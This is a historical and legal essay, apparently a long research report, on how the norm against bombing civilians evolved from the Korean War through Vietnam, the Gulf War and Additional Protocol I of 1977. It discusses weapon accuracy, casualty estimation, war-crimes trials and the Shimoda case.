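Conway-Lanz found no record of the generals discussing, even in private, the killing of civilians as something to aim at or benefit from. They stretched the term "military target" to cover almost every structure in North Korea, but not the people inside. He concludes that the norm persisted but that its emphasis moved to intention. When soldiers fought with spears or rifles, onlookers could usually tell from the act whether a soldier had meant to kill a bystander. With bombing, an air force could kill thousands of people and plausibly say that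 it had not meant to, and Americans came to regard such deaths as a tragedy of war but not a crime. In its 1956 manual, the US Army stated for the first time that civilians must not be the object of an attack "directed exclusively against them". The word "exclusively" could still permit attacks on almost any town, since nearly every town has a railway or a warehouse that could be called a military target.

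Catholic thinkers already had a stricter test, the principle of double effect, which comes from Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with both good and bad results if the person intends only the good result, the bad result is not the means of achieving it, and the good outweighs the bad. During the Korean War, the theologian Francis Connell used similar reasoning to argue that destroying a crucial military target might justify some civilian deaths. F. H. Drinkwater, a British theologian, objected that anyone who drops an atomic bomb on a city without warning is certain to kill tens of thousands of people, and that it is hypocrisy to call those deaths unintended. His objection applies almost as well to incendiaries dropped on Sinuiju.

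Other historians think claims that civilian deaths were unintended only hid the continued bombing of civilians. An essay published by Common Dreams (2017) describes the bombing of Korea and Indochina as an extension of the terror bombing of the Second World War. In the American archives, Kim found photographs of a burning thatched farmhouse that the air force had labelled "enemy barracks". He also cites a pilot, Raymond Sturgeon, who told an interviewer decades later that his unit had orders to hit civilians "because they did a lot of the work". Conway-Lanz could not find such an instruction among the generals, but if Sturgeon remembered correctly, some airmen received one.

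The attacks on irrigation dams are even harder to reconcile with Conway-Lanz's argument. In May 1953, just after farmers had planted the year's rice, American fighter-bombers broke two dams near Pyongyang. The first flood did military damage by wrecking six miles of railway. But an air staff study had also recommended such attacks because farmers whose crops were ruined would tend to blame the Communists for the war. The attacks were meant to work partly through civilian hunger and fear, so they fail the second condition of double effect.

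Korea therefore provides evidence of a norm in the blame that officers expected, but not in how their side chose targets. Ridgway and Stratemeyer's staff worried in private about being accused of attacking cities. But once the war went badly, their side spared hardly any targets for the sake of civilians.

### North and South Vietnam

According to Young, American politicians concluded from Korea that they should fight the next war without bringing China into it. When sustained bombing of North Vietnam began in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers approved the targets themselves. For long periods they kept aircraft away from central Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and a strip along the Chinese border.

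In a January 1966 memorandum later published with the Pentagon Papers, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, advised against striking the population as such because it would create "a counterproductive wave of revulsion abroad and at home" and increase the risk of war with China and the Soviet Union. He then proposed studying attacks on locks and dams, which might cause widespread starvation without drowning anyone. He evidently expected people to condemn the bombing of civilians and to object much less to starving them.

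No such limits protected most of South Vietnam, the country the United States was defending. The air force bombed its countryside for years, almost entirely with unguided weapons. A typical mission of six B-52s could devastate an area half a mile wide and three miles long, and the planes flew too high for people on the ground to hear them coming. Major Billings, who flew a small spotter plane, told the journalist Jonathan Schell that he identified the enemy by whether they ran away. By Young's figures, the United States dropped 8 million tons of bombs on Indochina, four times as much as it dropped in all of the Second World War.

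The rules were tight where a mistake might bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. Concern for civilians would instead have made them tightest over friendly territory.

### December 1972

Peace talks stalled late in 1972, and President Richard Nixon ordered a three-day "maximum effort" by B-52s and smaller aircraft against the Hanoi and Haiphong areas, according to HistoryNet. The raids lasted from 18 to 29 December, with a pause on Christmas Day. The BBC's *North Vietnam, 1972* reports that bombs on the night of 26 December destroyed more than 2,000 homes around Kham Thien, a shopping street in Hanoi, and killed about 280 people. *This Day In History* counts 1,318 civilians killed in Hanoi during the whole campaign. North Vietnam claimed more than 1,600 deaths in all.

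The United States killed at least sixty times as many people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 as it killed in Hanoi in eleven days in December 1972. Yet B-52s dropped roughly 15,000 tons of bombs that December, about nine times the load that burned Tokyo. Their crews aimed high explosives at rail yards, depots and airfields, whereas LeMay's crews had aimed incendiaries at wooden houses. North Vietnam had also moved much of Hanoi's population to the countryside, so American care was not the only reason for the low death toll.

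The reaction was far stronger than in 1945 or 1950. *Le Monde* compared the raids to the destruction of Guernica. The *Guardian* called them the action of "a man blinded by fury" or unable to see the consequences of what he was doing. *The Christmas bombings of Hanoi in retrospect*, from the Vietnamese state radio broadcaster VOV, quotes the *Daily Mirror* as saying that the bombing had made the world "recoil with revulsion". The pope and the UN secretary-general, Kurt Waldheim, expressed concern. In the United States, antiwar activists accused the government of carpet bombing, and Mike Mansfield, who led the Democrats in the Senate, called the raids a Stone Age tactic.

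The government denied bombing civilian targets, as it had in every earlier war. In *Christmas Past*, an activist's account, Elmer calls the denial a lie and points out that B-52s hit Hanoi's largest hospital, Bach Mai, on both 19 and 22 December. The hospital stood near a military airfield, so the two hits don't prove that anyone aimed at it. But by 1972 much of the press would no longer give the air force the benefit of the doubt.

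Some of the anger had little to do with civilians. The war was already unpopular, and the raids looked like a broken promise because Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had announced in October that peace was at hand. But critics who compared the raids with Guernica were objecting to the bombing of civilians.

A smaller episode from that summer is easier to interpret. In July, after Waldheim repeated reports that American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam's river dykes, Nixon denied that the dykes were targets and officials called the damage accidental. Nineteen years earlier, the US Air Force had deliberately broken dams in Korea and then described the operation in its own professional journal.

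### A norm revived?

Ward Thomas thinks the norm against bombing civilians returned during the Cold War and has strengthened since. In *The Ethics of Destruction*, his chapter *Aerial Bombing since 1945* is subtitled "A Norm Revived". *Constructing Death*, a review by Isacoff (2002), describes Thomas's distinction between two kinds of norm. A power-maintenance norm, such as the one against assassinating foreign leaders, serves strong states and can become so habitual that governments seldom consider breaking it. A convention-dependent norm lasts only while states keep observing it toward one another. Thomas puts the bombing norm in this weaker group, which explains why it collapsed so fast after the first breaches of 1940.

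The theory explains the norm's collapse better than its revival. If the norm depended on practice, the burning of North Korea should have ended it. Yet Thomas finds a core of agreement throughout that bombing civilians was wrong, which is close to what Conway-Lanz means when he says the norm persisted. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, because Conway-Lanz mostly describes what people believed and said, which changed little, while Thomas mostly describes what air forces did, which changed a great deal.

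Isacoff's main complaint is that Thomas relies almost entirely on Western cases and sources. Thomas concedes that Soviet conduct in Afghanistan in the 1980s may count against a general revival of the norm. This evidence suggests that it had revived by then mainly among Western governments.

### Which causes fit the dates?

Fear of a wider war explains most of the actual limits on targets. Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, restricted the bombing of North Korea in June 1950 mainly to avoid provoking the Soviet Union, and MacArthur's exceptions that November had a similar purpose. Kim observes that the ban on bombing across the Chinese and Soviet borders held until the armistice, while the ban on bombing cities lasted four months. Nuclear weapons made a wider war much more frightening, but this fear protected only civilians whose country had a dangerous ally. The fear also doesn't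 explain why anyone in London or Paris was ashamed of the raids on Hanoi.

Limited war aims are a weaker explanation for restraint than they seem. *Clipping the Eagle's Wings* (2013), a thesis on the Korean air war, notes that every air war since 1950 has been limited. But in Korea, the United States widened its bombing to every town just as it reduced its aim to restoring the old border after China intervened. Limited wars may still have encouraged restraint by sparing governments the desperation that had led them to burn cities before. Conway-Lanz suspects that Americans since Vietnam have been luckier in their wars than their predecessors, but no more virtuous.

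The moral reckoning with the Second World War is hard to date. The trials came too early to explain a change that became visible only in 1972, and public opinion moved slowly. A poll by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that approval of the Hiroshima bombing had fallen to 46 percent by 2015, but they warned against reading the fall as a new refusal to kill civilians. In their survey about an imaginary war with Iran, most Americans approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. The war's clearest contribution was to give people comparisons, such as Guernica, to use against their own governments.

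Television arrived as bombing civilians was becoming shameful, but the loudest outcry was about Hanoi, where American crews could rarely film. They worked mostly from Saigon, so they could film the war in the South, where the bombing was heaviest.

Protest fits better, because Korea had almost no protest movement and Vietnam had a large one, which gave people reason to distrust official statements of every kind. The political scientist Neta Crawford treats Vietnam as the turning point for this reason. Conway-Lanz thinks it was not so crucial, since the emphasis on intention was in place by 1956. Both can be right if the rule came first and protesters later made it damaging to be caught breaking it.

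Of the various people and organizations that pressed for the norm, the International Committee of the Red Cross came closest to Finnemore and Sikkink's model of a norm entrepreneur. After the Korean War it circulated draft rules to protect civilians from indiscriminate warfare, and in 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed a Red Cross resolution against attacking civilian populations as such. Theologians and philosophers revived just war theory, and Michael Walzer wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* after campaigning against the war in Vietnam. Telford Taylor, a chief prosecutor at Nuremberg, was in Hanoi with the singer Joan Baez during the December raids and described the damage for American readers.

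Other critics of bombing civilians had selfish reasons. The admirals of 1949 wanted the air force's budget. The Soviet Union condemned American bombing in Korea at every opportunity. This was propaganda, but Acheson felt obliged to answer the accusation in public, and Stratemeyer's staff hoped to avoid it.

### Cascade or slow accretion?

The change took at least twenty-two years. American newspapers accepted the burning of Sinuiju in 1950, but much of the Western press condemned the raids on Hanoi in 1972. If the change also required a binding treaty, it took twenty-seven years, because states did not adopt one until 1977.

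Even then the norm had not reached nuclear planning, where both superpowers relied on threatening to destroy cities. In 1983, while American Catholic bishops were preparing a letter condemning attacks on population centres, the White House told them that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". The bishops noted that planners had identified sixty military targets in Moscow alone. MacArthur had used much the same reasoning about North Korean villages, but in a military order, whereas the Reagan administration was answering a question from the bishops.

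This history does not look like a cascade, and the undergraduate thesis *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the bombing norm has never followed Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, because it has repeatedly strengthened and weakened without dying. Baker measures the norm's strength in each period by how often international bodies invoke it and criticize breaches, and by how far treaties and institutions embody it. Her results suggest that pressure from others mattered most and that the leading power often weakened the norm. But her method depends on reading the law correctly. She takes the 1949 Geneva Conventions as a very clear ban on targeting civilians, whereas Conway-Lanz shows that they barely addressed bombing, because the American and British delegations had opposed restrictions.

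If the norm had spread in a cascade, many governments would have changed their rules within a few years, including governments with no protesters at home, and cited one another as the reason. The known steps were an army manual in 1956, a UN resolution in 1968 and a treaty in 1977, which came about a decade apart and had separate causes. Countries without bombers gave up nothing by voting for limits at the UN, or at Geneva in 1932, so those votes are weak evidence either way. Targeting records would be much better evidence. If planners in several countries began removing cities from their target lists at about the same time, and wrote that other governments would no longer tolerate such attacks, their records would show a cascade that isn't visible in public sources. Many of the American records that could answer the question are still secret.

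## Did better weapons make restraint cheap?

By the time much of the Western press condemned the raids on Hanoi, the US Air Force had begun using guided bombs. Air forces may have stopped burning cities because they had found a better way to destroy their targets. They may also have decided that burning cities had never worked. If either explanation fully accounts for the change, the norm deserves little credit, because a government gives up nothing by abandoning a useless or outdated method.

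### Did bombing cities work?

The first large body of evidence came from the side that did the bombing. In November 1944 the American secretary of war set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987), with positions for 300 civilians and 850 military staff. Its teams followed the Allied armies into Germany, where they inspected several hundred factories and cities, found official records, and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders.

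The Survey concluded that British raids on cities before autumn 1944 "did not substantially affect the course of German war production". In the ten bombed cities it studied most closely, output usually recovered within weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, where they suffered relatively little damage. German industry also had spare capacity. Many plants ran only one shift a day, so managers could replace wrecked machines with idle ones.

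The raids did damage morale. Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey judged that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender. But they had no vote, and most kept going to work. Hamburg came closest to being an exception. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly, but no later raid had the same effect.

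Attacks on fuel did much more. Monthly output from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons when the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September, after heavier raids followed the Normandy landings. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no petrol and the Soviets overran them. Attacks on railways and canals then cut off the coal that powered the rest of the economy. The Survey called Allied air power "decisive" in Western Europe, but based this verdict mostly on control of the air, support for the invasion, and the collapse of fuel and transport.

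In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape asked the narrower question of whether bombing makes a government give in before its enemy has defeated it. He examined every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, forty by the count in his later article *Hammer and Anvil* (2022). For each, he assessed whether the target government accepted the attacker's demands and how much bombing contributed to the result compared with armies and navies.

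Pape distinguished four strategies for coercing an enemy by bombing. Punishment hurts civilians so that their government will stop fighting. Risk does the same but increases the harm gradually. Decapitation attacks leaders and their communications. Denial destroys the forces and supplies that the enemy needs to win. He found that punishment rarely, if ever, works and that decapitation seldom does. When coercion succeeded, it was usually through denial, and aircraft achieved denial best by working with a friendly army to attack enemy troops in the field.

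Pape's most useful comparison is between two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. The first, from 1965 to 1968, achieved nothing. The second, in 1972, killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet it helped produce a settlement. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which depended on massed troops and supplies that aircraft could destroy. The United States was also asking for less by 1972, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison is still hard to reconcile with the idea that more civilian suffering brings more concessions.

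Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, summarize the main replies to Pape. John Warden, who drew up the first plan for the 1991 air campaign, thought Pape undervalued attacks on leaders. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued that he gave bombing too little credit for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. Much also depends on Pape's definition of success. He counts the bombing of Germany as a failure because Allied armies had to fight their way to Berlin, though bombing made that much easier. The historian Adam Tooze describes the attacks on Germany's economy and transport after September 1944 as "devastating". Phillips O'Brien argues that air and sea power did more than land power to defeat Germany.

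These replies make a good case that bombing helped win the war, but most concern factories, fuel and railways. Venable and Lukasik agree with Pape that punishing civilians is unlikely to work. The strongest evidence for city bombing itself comes from the Ruhr, where Tooze credits the RAF's area raids in 1943 with halting the growth of German arms production for months. The Survey also conceded that rising German output was not conclusive, because Germany might have produced still more without the raids. So city bombing probably achieved something, but far less than Trenchard and Douhet had promised.

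Kosovo is the one later case in which punishment may have worked. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, killing about 500 civilians, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic withdrew from the province. Venable and Lukasik think he did so partly because attacks on targets deep inside Serbia convinced him that NATO would destroy the country's infrastructure. Pape thinks he was more afraid of a ground invasion.

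The disappointing results of bombing cities don't explain why air forces stopped burning them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in September 1945, and the United States burned North Korea's cities five years later. Officers who wanted to keep bombing cities could quote the Survey's judgment that air power had been "decisive" and ignore its findings about morale and production.

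### The arithmetic of accuracy

Weapons engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the bombs fall. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely in one direction as in another, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance r of the aim point is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²),

a formula set out in Alan Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory*. If a force drops n bombs and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − P)^n. For a 90 percent chance, n has to be about 3.32 × (CEP/r)². The number of bombs therefore grows with the square of the error, and a force that is ten times less accurate needs a hundred times as many.

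For a target with a radius of 30 metres, about the size of a large factory building, the results are:

| CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Bombs expected to land more than 200 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.06% | about 3,700 | about 3,600 |
| 100 m | 6% | 37 | 2 |
| 10 m | 99.8% | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows why good intentions did little to protect people who lived near factories. At a CEP of a kilometre, an air force trying to hit only a factory still has to drop thousands of bombs on the surrounding district. The British crews of 1941 were even less accurate, and most missed by more than five miles.

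American planners did similar calculations during the war. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the 1942 air war plan, allotted 1,728 bombs to a single German power plant. The planners assumed that half the bombs would land within 1,000 feet of the target, and expected 264 to hit the plant and only 19 of those to hit the turbine house. The Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet. By the formula, this implies a CEP of nearly 1,800 feet, so a force would need about three times as many bombs as the planners assumed.

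Better training could not have closed the gap, because small mistakes had large effects. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of a bomb that took 38 seconds to fall. If the crew misjudged their speed by two miles an hour and their altitude by 25 feet, the bomb landed 115 feet from where they expected. A standard 500-pound bomb was lethal only within 60 to 90 feet.

Guided bombs solved this problem by correcting their course as they fell. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light shone on the target. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, reports that the United States first tried them in combat in 1968, when nearly half hit their targets and their typical error was 10 to 15 feet. But the air force did not fully embrace them until 1991, partly because its fighter pilots took pride in their skill at dive bombing. Laser guidance also needs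 clear air. In 1999 the United States introduced a satellite-guided bomb that worked through cloud and had a CEP of about 4 metres. It cost less than $33,000, compared with almost $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

Guided weapons made up 9 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 war with Iraq, according to Air Force Magazine (2000). Laser-guided bombs alone were 4.3 percent, but they did 75 percent of the damage. The guided share rose to roughly 30 percent in Kosovo in 1999 and roughly two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Watts (2006), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, counts 17,162 guided weapons in the 1991 war, 6,708 in Kosovo and 17,799 in the 2003 invasion. The United States therefore used almost the same number of guided weapons in both wars against Iraq. The guided share rose because the United States dropped far fewer unguided bombs, roughly 9,000 in 2003 compared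 with more than 150,000 in 1991.

The armed forces exaggerated how accurate the new weapons were. After the 1991 war, the air force said that bombs from its F-117 stealth aircraft had hit 80 percent of the time. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the rate between 41 and 60 percent. Even 41 percent was a huge improvement on the Second World War.

Guided weapons arrived too late to have created the norm, since they were still a small minority of munitions nineteen years after the outcry over Hanoi. But they made the norm much easier to follow. In 1942 the British government believed it had to choose between bombing whole cities and barely bombing Germany. By 1999 an air force could usually destroy a building with a bomb or two, so burning the surrounding district would have been both criminal and wasteful. This precision also removed the excuse that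 an air force had no other way to hit its target.

### A direct hit on a shelter

Circular error probable (CEP) measures how far bombs fall from the aim point, but not whether civilians are there. On 13 February 1991, two F-117s hit a building in Amiriyah, a middle-class suburb of Baghdad, with bunker-penetrating bombs. The bombs penetrated the building as designed and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside.

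*Chasing Success* (Sewall 2016), a study for the US Air Force's research institute, reconstructs the decision to bomb the building, which the allies called Al Firdos. President George H. W. Bush had told the air force to minimize civilian casualties. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency believed the building was a command bunker used by the Iraqi secret police. A sign outside, in English and Arabic, identified it as a public shelter. Air planners at first thought the evidence of military use was too weak, but they added the building to the target list as more intelligence came in. A key intelligence officer saw no evidence that civilians were using it. Iraq's foreign minister first said 400 people had died, but his government later told the United Nations that 204 had.

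General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the president that the choice of target had "passed the commonsense test". In a poll of Americans, 80 percent blamed the Iraqi government for the deaths, and only 13 percent wanted US forces to take more care.

Powell restricted the bombing anyway because he feared that another such strike would break up the coalition, which included several Arab states. Washington began approving urban targets itself, and commanders had to justify each one in advance. Bridges in the city and bunkers that might contain civilians were now off limits. The United States stopped bombing Baghdad for five days and hit only five more targets there before the war ended two weeks later.

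This comes close to the most persuasive sign of a norm, which is an air force passing up targets it could hit without fear of reprisal. But the Americans gave up little. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, said he could have gotten permission for any target important enough, and the ground war was about to begin. American leaders also worried more about their allies' reaction than about the deaths themselves. But that reaction was dangerous only because so many people in the allied countries thought the killing was wrong. The burning of Sinuiju in 1950 had brought no comparable pressure to stop.

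### Predicting civilian deaths

Sewall argues that the air force learned from Amiriyah and from later incidents in the Balkans that politicians restricted the bombing when bombs killed civilians. The service could therefore protect its own freedom to operate by protecting civilians. She doesn't think airmen changed for moral reasons, because they already believed they were acting ethically.

Before the 1991 war, the air force studied weapon failures and human error to judge how dangerous its bombing would be for people in Baghdad. In Bosnia in 1995, General Michael Ryan personally approved every target because he assumed NATO would end the campaign if it killed many civilians. While patrolling the no-fly zones over Iraq, American crews learned to match weapons more closely to targets and experimented with a bomb with no explosive in it.

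By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners routinely estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. They worked out which civilian buildings lay within the bomb's blast area and how many people were likely to be inside at the time of the strike. If the estimate was too high, they could switch to a smaller bomb, change the fuse or angle, or strike at night. If they still expected thirty or more civilian deaths, they needed the defense secretary's approval.

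These efforts raised public expectations. The Pentagon had shown television viewers bombs flying down air shafts, so viewers wondered why other bombs hit homes. Governments raised expectations further with their promises. In 2014 President Barack Obama said that American strikes against terrorists required "near certainty of no civilian casualties". Sewall describes the air force as struggling to meet expectations that its own success had raised, because each improvement made the remaining deaths harder to excuse.

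The armed forces were much less interested in counting the people they had actually killed. During the 1991 war, an American official told reporters, "We are not in the body count business." In 2009, when critics blamed air strikes for many civilian deaths in Afghanistan, air force analysts tried to check the claim and discovered that the military had no systematic records of such deaths. The best data they could find belonged to Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organization. Without these records, the air force had no reliable way to tell whether its estimates were right.

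### Procedure over outcome

Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, say that people judged air forces by their procedures before guided bombs existed. They think the US Air Force's move towards precision strengthened the norm against bombing civilians, whereas the usual account is that a stronger norm pushed the air force towards precision.

They coded the moral arguments in 79 newspaper and law journal articles on air power published between the early 1920s and 1935, and found opinion almost evenly divided over whether bombers ought to spare civilians. Officers at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama meanwhile wanted a mission that the army would tolerate but that still gave them some independence. They thought the new B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the navy had sponsored for attacking ships, would let them cripple an enemy by destroying its power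 stations, oil plants and railways. The officers then defended this plan with the arguments that their critics had used against bombing.

Goddard and Larkin argue that this changed what discrimination meant. Airmen began to judge attacks by whether crews had followed precision methods rather than by whether civilians had died. In 1941 one American commander calculated that nine hits on a set of canal locks would take more than 120 bombers and 1,000 bombs. By the new standard this was a precise attack, because every crew would be aiming at the locks. Bombing through cloud by radar also counted as precise, although commanders knew it would kill more civilians.

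Goddard and Larkin believe many officers took the standard seriously, and point out that the Americans kept bombing by day despite terrible losses. In one raid on Schweinfurt, the Germans shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers. General Carl Spaatz complained privately that the RAF wanted the Americans to share the blame for attacks on morale. But many officers also thought precision bombing was the quickest way to win. In 1934 Major Harold George, an instructor at the school, told a federal commission that he preferred military targets for their results, not on humanitarian grounds.

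The argument works less well for Tokyo, where crews aimed incendiaries at residential districts. It also doesn't easily explain why Emmett O'Donnell, a senior American bomber commander, wanted MacArthur to announce in 1950 that the air force would burn Korean cities as it had burned Japan's. If the standard had settled by the late 1930s, an officer of his rank should have known that his proposal violated it.

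The idea that better weapons made restraint easier fits more recent wars better. Powell defended the Amiriyah strike by explaining how his officers had chosen the target. The 1991 precautions covered people the bombs might kill directly, but the same plan called for attacks on electricity and other services that civilians shared with the Iraqi army. Sewall notes that the damage had lasting effects on Iraqis that planners had not anticipated. No one's estimate would have included a patient who died weeks later because a hospital had no power.

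There is a reasonable case for judging commanders by their procedures, because they control how carefully they choose a target but not whether a family moves into a bunker the night before. If only outcomes mattered, a careful but unlucky officer would look worse than a reckless but lucky one. But careful procedures protect civilians only if they reduce deaths, and an air force can't know whether they do unless it counts those deaths.

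### Fewer deaths per strike, but more strikes

Civilian deaths in an air campaign depend on the number of strikes as well as on how many civilians each one kills. If accuracy makes strikes less expensive and less likely to draw blame, governments may order more of them. Goddard and Larkin think this has happened in Iraq and Syria, where commanders became more willing to bomb inside cities. They quote an American major's account of the battle for Mosul, in which precision strikes followed enemy leaders from building to building, destroying one after another. Evangelista similarly argues that drones have made the United States more willing to kill people outside recognized war zones.

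The no-fly zones over Iraq are another example. For more than a decade after 1991, American and British aircraft patrolled them and occasionally bombed Iraqi air defences, and few people in either country paid attention. In 1999 the United Nations humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, Hans von Sponeck, reported that the air strikes had killed more than 100 civilians. Britain and the United States replied that he was exceeding his mandate.

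None of this proves that accuracy causes more bombing, because nobody can observe how many strikes the same governments would have ordered with only unguided bombs. In Mosul, the alternative might have been artillery, which could have killed more people. The worry is most convincing where the alternative is to do nothing, as it often is with drone strikes far from any battlefield.

Some American generals accept the same reasoning about nuclear weapons. The United States has fitted its B61 bomb with a guidance system, so that a smaller explosion can destroy the same target. Evangelista quotes General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, as saying that a lower yield and less fallout could make a president see the bomb as "more usable". Another retired general, Norton Schwartz, agreed but thought this was an advantage, because an enemy who believed the United States might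 use the bomb would be less likely to provoke an attack. Schwartz's argument depends on the bomb staying unused, so it doesn't apply to conventional guided bombs, which governments use regularly.

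## What did law and reputation add?

Accurate weapons make it easier to spare civilians, but an air force can aim a guided bomb at an apartment block as easily as at a bunker. Its choice of target depends partly on the consequences its government expects. In the decades after 1945, governments slowly made the bombing of civilians illegal, and being accused of it became more damaging. The legal change began badly, with trials that did not address such bombing.

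### Why nobody stood trial for bombing cities

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the Allies drew up in August 1945 to try German leaders, listed the "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" as a war crime. Prosecutors could have applied this to the bombing of Warsaw or Rotterdam, but the defendants could have pointed to the Allies' own bombing of German cities. *Governing from Above* (Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, 2020), a history of bombing and international law, describes the questioning of General Alfred Jodl, operations chief of the German high command. When a prosecutor asked him how many thousands of civilians had died in the bombing of Belgrade, Jodl replied that it was surely only a tenth of the number killed in Dresden.

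Lawyers call this defence tu quoque, Latin for "you too". It doesn't make an act legal, but it can make a prosecution too embarrassing to bring. Telford Taylor acknowledged in his final report on the trials that prosecutors had brought no charges over the air war because every side had bombed cities.

The people whom courts convicted in connection with the air raids on Japan were Japanese. James Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) describes a case from Fukuoka, which American incendiaries had burned in June 1945. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, a group of officers there took seventeen captured American airmen outside the city and beheaded them. They were acting under a 1942 Japanese law that made air raids on Japan a capital crime. In 1948 a military commission convicted 25 officers of murder and sentenced nine of them to death,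 though MacArthur later commuted the sentences.

Prosecutors at the main Tokyo trial also charged Japanese leaders over the execution of captured airmen. The Indian judge, Radhabinod Pal, wrote a dissent that would have acquitted every defendant. In it, he wrote that the real horror of air warfare was "the havoc which can be wrought by the indiscriminate launching of bombs", not the killing of a few captured crews.

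The tribunals' silence left lawyers unsure what the law was. The 1944 edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard textbook, stated that the law protected non-combatants from indiscriminate bombing. The 1952 edition said it protected them only from such bombing when it was "directed primarily against them" to cause terror or for similar reasons. Under that wording, a government that had burned a city could reply that it had mainly wanted to destroy the factories.

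### What the 1949 Geneva Conventions left out

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 was the first treaty devoted entirely to civilians, but it mostly protects people "in the hands of" an enemy or an occupying power. Most of its protections therefore cover a family in an occupied town but not a family being bombed in a city the enemy doesn't control. A few provisions cover everyone in a country at war, but these chiefly help the sick, the old, children and pregnant women, and they put no general limit on bombing.

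The omission was deliberate. Jean Pictet, who led much of the Red Cross's work on the new treaties, supported a resolution to protect whole populations against "blind" weapons, by which he meant atomic and carpet bombing. According to Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, the head of the organization's legal division dropped the idea because it might antagonize the British and Americans and wreck the convention. Soviet delegates then proposed making the extermination of civilian populations a crime, partly to embarrass the same two governments. Western delegations blocked the proposal because their military officials feared losing a weapon they still planned to use.

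The Red Cross may have been right to leave bombing out of the treaty. The draft rules of 1923 had limited bombing quite precisely, and no government ratified them. Without such limits, the Red Cross got a treaty that the strongest air powers would sign.

### A verdict on Hiroshima

In 1955 five survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki sued the Japanese government for compensation because it had given up its citizens' claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty. The lead plaintiff, Ryuichi Shimoda, had lost four daughters and a son at Hiroshima.

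To rule on the claim, the Tokyo District Court considered whether the atomic bombings were illegal, and in December 1963 it found that they were. No treaty on air warfare was in force in 1945, so the judges reasoned from the Hague conventions of 1907 and the unratified draft of 1923. They defined a defended city as one that was resisting occupation by ground troops. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far from any ground fighting, so both counted as undefended even if they had anti-aircraft guns. Bombers could lawfully attack only particular military objectives in an undefended city. An atomic bomb was too powerful to be limited to such objectives, and the judges held that dropping one was indiscriminate bombing even if the crew had aimed at a military target.

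This definition restored some meaning to the word "undefended", which aircraft had made almost useless. It also had implications well beyond atomic weapons, since most of the cities LeMay burned were just as far from the front. The court allowed an exception for dense clusters of strongly defended military targets, if the damage to everything else was comparatively small.

The survivors still lost, because the judges held that individuals couldn't claim damages under international law and that the peace treaty had therefore not taken any right away from them. The ruling bound no other government, and the court did not need to decide whether the attack was legal to dismiss the claim. But a court had now examined an Allied air attack and found it illegal, which the postwar tribunals had avoided doing.

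### The Protocol of 1977

Governments finally wrote binding rules on bombing in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, negotiated at a conference in Geneva from 1974 to 1977. The protocol covers wars between states and applies to air attacks on land targets. Five of its provisions correspond closely to things air forces had done.

| Article | Rule | An earlier practice it would prohibit |
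|---|---|---|
| 48 | Armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives | Britain's 1942 directive against the morale of German workers |
| 51(2) | No attacks on civilians as such, and no violence meant primarily to spread terror among them | Mussolini's 1938 attack on the centre of Barcelona |
| 51(5)(a) | No bombing that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town as a single objective | The burning of Sinuiju in 1950 |
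| 51(5)(b) | No attack expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | Dropping thousands of unguided bombs on a town to hit one minor factory |
| 51(6) | No attacks on civilians in reprisal | The RAF's Mannheim raid after the bombing of Coventry |

Other articles settle arguments from the 1930s and 1940s. Anyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, so a munitions worker counts as one even though an enemy may bomb the factory. A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite advantage at the time, so a nation's morale cannot be a target. The Protocol also restricts attacks on food supplies, irrigation works and dams. The American raids on Korean dams in May 1953 would have been very hard to defend under these rules.

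The rules still leave attackers a good deal of discretion. The Protocol doesn't define how far apart two targets must be to count as clearly separated, which favours a force with inaccurate bombs. It also gives no number or formula for "excessive". A commander has to weigh expected civilian deaths against expected military gain, although the two have no common unit. The test depends on what the commander expected beforehand, so an attack may be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills many civilians, or unlawful even if it kills none.

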